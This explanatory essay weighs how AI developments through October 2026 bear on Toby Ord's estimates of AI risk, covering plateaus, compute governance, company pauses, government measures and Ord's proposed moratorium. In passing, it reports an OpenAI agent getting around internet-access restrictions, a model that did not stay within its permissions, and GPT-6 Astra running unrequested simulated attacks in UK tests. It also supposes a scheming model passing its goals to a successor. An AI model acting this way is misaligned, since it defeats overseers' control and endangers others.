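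In the July 2026 interview, Ord made a similar distinction within mathematics. An AI system can take a formal statement and try to prove it, but somebody first has to choose an interesting statement from infinitely many. Ord most admires mathematicians who create new theories, which let people ask questions they could not have asked before. Before Claude Shannon invented information theory, nobody could have stated a theorem about how much information a noisy channel carries. Ord said AI systems "haven't shown that they can do that at all".

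When Wiblin said he expected this ability soon, Ord agreed that it might come. He pointed out that calculators took over about half of mathematicians' work and software later took over most of their algebra, and that each time people found a higher kind of work to do. That history supports him on timing, but it is weaker support for a permanent limit, since machines eventually took over each of the lower kinds of work. It can also take years to recognise that a new theory is important, and systems able to do original proofs were very new in 2026.

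He also finds that current models make at least one blatant error in an hour of conversation, as well as errors that only a specialist would catch. He worries that companies have optimised them to convince users, so their answers may be getting harder to disprove without becoming more accurate. If he is right, people overestimate these systems most in subjects where answers are hardest to check.

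### AI that improves AI

AI systems might find their own way past a plateau. In Yudkowsky's older picture, one program repeatedly rewrites its own code until it is far beyond human intelligence. Ord thinks the modern version is a slower loop, in which thousands of researchers work with AI systems that gradually take over more of the work. He doubts that this will cause an explosion of ability, because writing code may not be what holds research back. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and think of new designs, which takes the kind of creativity he finds missing from AI's work in mathematics. Even if AI could do all of this, he says, progress might level off as the problems became harder.

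He says only that an explosion probably won't happen, and he still finds one credible. A temporary acceleration would be dangerous in his view too:

- AI might speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment.
- A scheming model could pass its goals on to the model it helped to design.
- Five years of progress in one year could skip the smaller accidents that usually prompt people to regulate a technology.
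- The first laboratory to speed up could gain a lead of many years' worth of progress over the others.

### The effect on the conditional risk

If AI did stop near the human level in everything, Ord's argument would be much weaker, because it depends on machines outwitting humanity. Such a machine wouldn't be AGI in his 2020 sense, so a lasting plateau would lower the chance of AGI as well as the danger. But thousands of fast copies of an AI that matched a skilled human hacker would still be dangerous.

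The possibility of a plateau never justified a large reduction in the risk estimate, though, because Ord said only that one might happen. Suppose someone in 2024 gave a plateau a one-in-four chance and thought it would cut the conditional risk from 20% to 8%. Their overall conditional risk would have been 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 20%, or 17%. If the results since then lower the chance of a plateau to one in twenty, the overall figure rises by 2.4 percentage points to 19.4%. That is still just below Ord's original one in five, which he estimated without assuming a plateau.

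If AI progress slows beyond the human level, people get some extra time, but this lowers the risk only if they use it. There is no sign of such a slowdown yet.

The evidence best fits uneven progress, with AI far above people where a computer can check the work and much closer to them elsewhere. This would make some routes to a takeover harder, since governing a country offers few quick tests of success. But it would help with hacking, because a program can easily check whether a break-in worked. It would also speed up research on AI capabilities more than some alignment research, because nobody can reliably check whether a model cares about people. If the gap between the two grows, the conditional risk could rise above one in five even without an intelligence explosion.

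## Compute costs, the corporate race and government oversight

The technology is less reassuring in 2026 than Ord found it in 2024, so more depends on what people do. He thought then that the laboratories' dependence on corporate compute and the race between the largest companies had raised the risk, and that governments' new interest had lowered it. All three factors have changed a great deal since.

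### Who pays for the chips

In 2025 Ord told 80,000 Hours that compute bills keep growing because developers have to use about a million times as much compute to halve a model's remaining error. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 11% of the remaining error, and the next tenfold increase costs ten times as much again.

Companies have been willing to pay for compute. After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

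The laboratories are far richer than they were in 2024 but still can't pay for this alone. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026). Even if it spent all of that on hardware, it would spend less than a tenth of what the four giants planned.

Such sums make stopping expensive. If the four companies spent the whole $725 billion on equipment that lasts five years, that equipment would lose about $2.8 billion in value every week, even if nobody used it. The people who paid for it would have good reason to resist a laboratory that wanted to leave it idle, as Ord feared in 2024.

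One reader of Ord's talk pointed out that he had not mentioned that expensive hardware slows development and that governments can in theory track it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), published ten days after the talk, treated compute as a means of governing AI. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI.

The same dependence gives power to both investors and governments, but governments have to decide to use theirs, whereas investors use it all the time. The US has restricted chip exports to hold back China, but nobody has yet used control of chips to limit how capable AI becomes worldwide. Governments also know less about the hardware than the argument requires, since Ord says that many chips are untracked and that nobody knows how many have been smuggled into China. A 77% rise in spending in one year suggests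 that the price of chips has not deterred the largest companies from developing AI.

### Rules that count training compute

Lawmakers have tried to use compute mainly by setting thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and President Biden's executive order used 10²⁶. A threshold lets regulators concentrate on a few potentially dangerous models and leave the rest alone.

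Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that this approach may stop working as developers put more compute into inference, which means running a model after training. A model that reasons for longer about a question gives better answers, and the threshold doesn't count that compute. Ord offered a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective compute = pre-training + 0.7 × extra inference

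Someone could train a model with 10²⁴ operations, well below both thresholds, and then give it 10,000 times as much inference. By the rule, it would perform like a model trained with 10²⁶·⁸ operations, which is above both.

This can be surprisingly cheap. Ord approximates the total compute a system uses in its lifetime as

C ≈ ND + P + dNI

where N is the number of weights in the model, D the number of tokens it trains on, P the compute for later training, d the number of questions people ask it, and I the number of tokens it writes for each answer. His rough values for a model at the level of GPT-4 are 10¹² for N, 10¹³ for D and 1,000 for I, so pre-training takes about 10²⁵. Suppose somebody saves the model for a million important questions and lets it write a thousand times as much as usual on each. That adds 10⁶ × 10¹² × 10⁶, or 10²⁴, which is only a tenth of what pre-training took. Yet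 by the rule of thumb, the model would perform on those questions as if it had trained with more than a hundred times as much compute.

In practice, many methods reach a limit where further inference stops helping. Ord acknowledged this but noted that developers were raising that limit quickly and that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

Lawmakers could count inference too, but then the same model would be legal for one use and restricted for another, which is much harder to police than a rule about the model itself. They could instead set a lower threshold for models with the extra training that makes long reasoning useful. Ord thought this might keep thresholds workable, though it would make the rules more complicated. Companies can also spread inference over many sites, so a government would learn less by watching the largest data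 centres.

Some effects of higher running costs would reduce the risk. If a new model needs 100 times as much compute for each task, its owner can initially run only 1% as many copies. Stolen weights would be worth less, and freely downloadable models would spread dangerous abilities less easily, because anyone using them would still have to pay to run them.

Ord was more worried that companies might use the extra inference during training. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, its self-taught Go program. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations to find better moves than its network would choose on its own. DeepMind then trained the network to choose those moves without searching. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. After three days of training, the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated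 Lee Sedol.

If the same cycle works for language models, a company could make its best model much more capable without outsiders knowing. The compute would count towards the EU's threshold, but Ord says the oversight applies only once a company deploys the model in the EU. He concluded that laws requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans would be very valuable.

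Compute thresholds still identify the leading companies, which use enormous amounts of compute in training, partly because of the growth in reinforcement learning. But regulators can no longer assume that a model below the threshold is safe. The reader was right that hardware gives governments something to regulate, though regulating it takes more work than it seemed to in early 2024.

### Whether a company can still stop

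In 2024 Ord worried that the race would make it harder for a laboratory to stop if its systems became too dangerous. Anthropic gave him new grounds for this worry in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company in a close race would rarely have such a lead, so the exception covers most cases in which the pledge would have mattered.

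The companies' plans for the most dangerous period are also vague. The companies say they will use AI systems to work on safety once those systems can do most AI research. In his introduction to an interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Wiblin noted that no company had committed to a figure for how much of the AI systems' labour would go to safety, and that the pressure to compete "could be irresistible".

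Several companies then paused some of their training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

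Meanwhile, people in the industry had begun to ask for a slower race. Leading figures in AI signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in the summer. In a discussion recorded on 30 July by Nonzero (2026), the writer Robert Wright and Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US considered whether the signatories had asked for too little. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

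This is evidence against the strongest version of Ord's worry. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch while its rivals were close behind, which a company with no freedom to stop would not have done. It is weaker evidence that companies would stop in time, because most of these pauses followed incidents. They were also short. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 89 days, so two weeks is about a sixth of the doubling time. OpenAI also continued some of its work.

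The race continued despite the pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. Shelving a release also means that only the company's staff can see what the model can do, a loss of outside knowledge that Ord had warned about in 2025. Still, Amodei's proposals address the reason Anthropic gave for weakening its pledge, because a company that fears falling behind can stop with less risk if it knows that its competitors have stopped too.

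### What governments did after the talk

The measures Ord welcomed have had mixed fortunes.

| Measure of 2023 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| International summits on AI safety | Governments met again in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with less emphasis on safety; the US and the UK declined to sign the Paris declaration |
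| UK AI Safety Institute | The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it still tests leading models |
| US AI Safety Institute | The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |

The UK institute has lasted best. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested it with some of the company's safeguards switched off. The model carried out a simulated attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An outside body with such access can give governments warnings they would otherwise have to get from the company, but it cannot forbid a release.

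Governments have also passed binding laws. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In July, however, the EU postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

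These laws mostly make companies explain how they manage risks, which is close to the disclosure Ord wanted. They do less to stop a company that describes a danger accurately and goes ahead anyway.

The US government relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord under which each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). It was too early to tell whether the job would carry any power over the companies, and Trump had said he would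 never "stifle" AI.

Four days before the accord, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. The two governments had not agreed to any limits, but they could now use the dialogue to negotiate them.

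Ord had complained in July that governments paid too little attention to the chance of AGI coming very soon. In the extracts published by Wiblin (2026), he compared them to a town near a volcano whose experts disagree about whether it will erupt within a year or after ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early and earthworks in case it comes late, and it can't just plan for whichever date is more convenient. By this standard, the new incident channel is part of the preparation for early AGI, but nobody has started on the longer-term work needed in case AGI comes later.

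### Ord's case for a moratorium

Ord wants much more than this. He had already drawn lessons for AGI from earlier scientific moratoria, some of which he discussed in Forethought's *Inference scaling, AI agents and moratoria*. In July 2026 he made a fuller case in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, proposing that countries develop AI up to a certain point but prohibit systems that "completely dwarf the intellectual powers of humans".

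Ord preferred the word "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause ends by default, whereas under a moratorium people would have to make a case for going further. He thought at least half of humanity should favour superintelligence before anyone builds it. He did not know exactly where to set the limit. Options include a ceiling on capability, a limit on how fast capability may rise each year, and a cap on the number of tokens a company may spend on having AI do AI research. The token cap would be arbitrary, but Ord thought inspectors could check it fairly easily, at least in Western laboratories. He suggested a panel of five judges for disputed cases, since courts already interpret vague laws.

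Wiblin objected that the US and China don't trust each other. American negotiators are jaded about China, and soldiers who hear of a dangerous new weapon tend to want it before anyone else has it. Ord replied, using the logic of nuclear deterrence, that if one country were about to gain an AI that could disarm the other, the other would have a strong reason to threaten to use its nuclear weapons before they became worthless. A plan to win the race therefore works only if the rival fails to notice. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued for such a plan, has apparently been translated into Chinese five times.

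This is a good argument against trying to win, but it doesn't mean both sides will agree to stop. They may keep racing because they believe that superintelligence is far off, or that it will give them an advantage too small to provoke a war. Ord expects the danger to become obvious as superintelligence gets closer. He remembers cancelling his book tour early in the Covid pandemic, two weeks before it was clear to everyone that he had to. But the unity that Covid brought lasted only a few months, and fear of AI would have to last much longer to sustain years of treaty negotiations.

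Verification is the other main obstacle, and Ord thinks people give up on it too quickly. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union found they could verify cuts by sawing bombers in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. He suggested that each country could similarly bring a million advanced chips to Geneva, let the other test them, and then destroy them or hand them to an international body for humanitarian work. This would work even if neither side knew how many chips the other had.

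Equal cuts would favor the country with more chips, though. Suppose the US has ten million such chips and China has two million. If each gave up a million, the American advantage would grow from 5:1 to 9:1, so China would probably insist on proportional cuts, which require knowing each country's total. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips every year, so an agreement based on hardware would have to become stricter over time to keep capability from increasing.

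Wiblin also objected that a moratorium could come too early. Ord had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Wiblin didn't sign it, and now thinks the pause would have achieved almost nothing, because the models of the time were neither dangerous nor able to help with safety research. If a moratorium comes too early, people may decide it was a mistake and refuse to try again. Meanwhile, factories would keep making chips, and many companies would catch up with the leaders at the permitted limit, ready to race as soon as the moratorium ended.

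Ord agreed that this could happen, but he thought a moratorium might also get easier to maintain as investors wrote off their investments and people got used to it. If the worry was the stock of chips, governments could restrict ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The hardware's dependence on a few suppliers would help most here, but the Netherlands, where ASML has its headquarters, would have to shut down much of the business of one of its largest companies.

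A slowdown need not be as drastic as a moratorium. Daniel Kokotajlo discussed a plan for the US and China to slow AI down together in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Even under that plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Ord also supports a much smaller measure, a ban on training methods that would make a model's reasoning unreadable. No company has gone far in that direction, so none would lose much by agreeing. He relies on changing what researchers consider acceptable, and in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* he compares this to human cloning, which most scientists avoid because they don't want to do it. The comparison is limited because cloning people was never worth hundreds of billions of dollars to anyone.

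### Whether governance still offsets the race

In 2024 Ord could weigh the new race between AI companies against governments' new interest in AI and find that neither clearly outweighed the other. By October 2026 the race seemed to outweigh what governments had done. It had produced data centres and more capable models, which will exist whatever anyone decides later. Governments had produced some disclosure laws, a good testing institute in the UK and several promises, and one president had cancelled the most important American measure of 2023 with a signature. The best news came from the companies, which showed in the summer that they could stop for a while.

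Ord had already assumed some response to warnings and near misses when he made his one-in-ten estimate. The pauses, the accord and the talks with China came after a summer of such incidents, so they are roughly the response he had in mind. They are more a reason to keep his estimate where it was than to lower it.

In Ord's figures for all existential risks combined, the response he expected halved the total. If it also halved the risk from AI, that risk would be 20% without the response and 10% with it. Someone who now expects only three-quarters of that benefit should put the risk at 12.5%. Someone who thinks the talks with China will lead to a verified limit on superintelligence could reasonably estimate less than 10%, since such a treaty would be a stronger response than Ord seems to have counted on in 2020.
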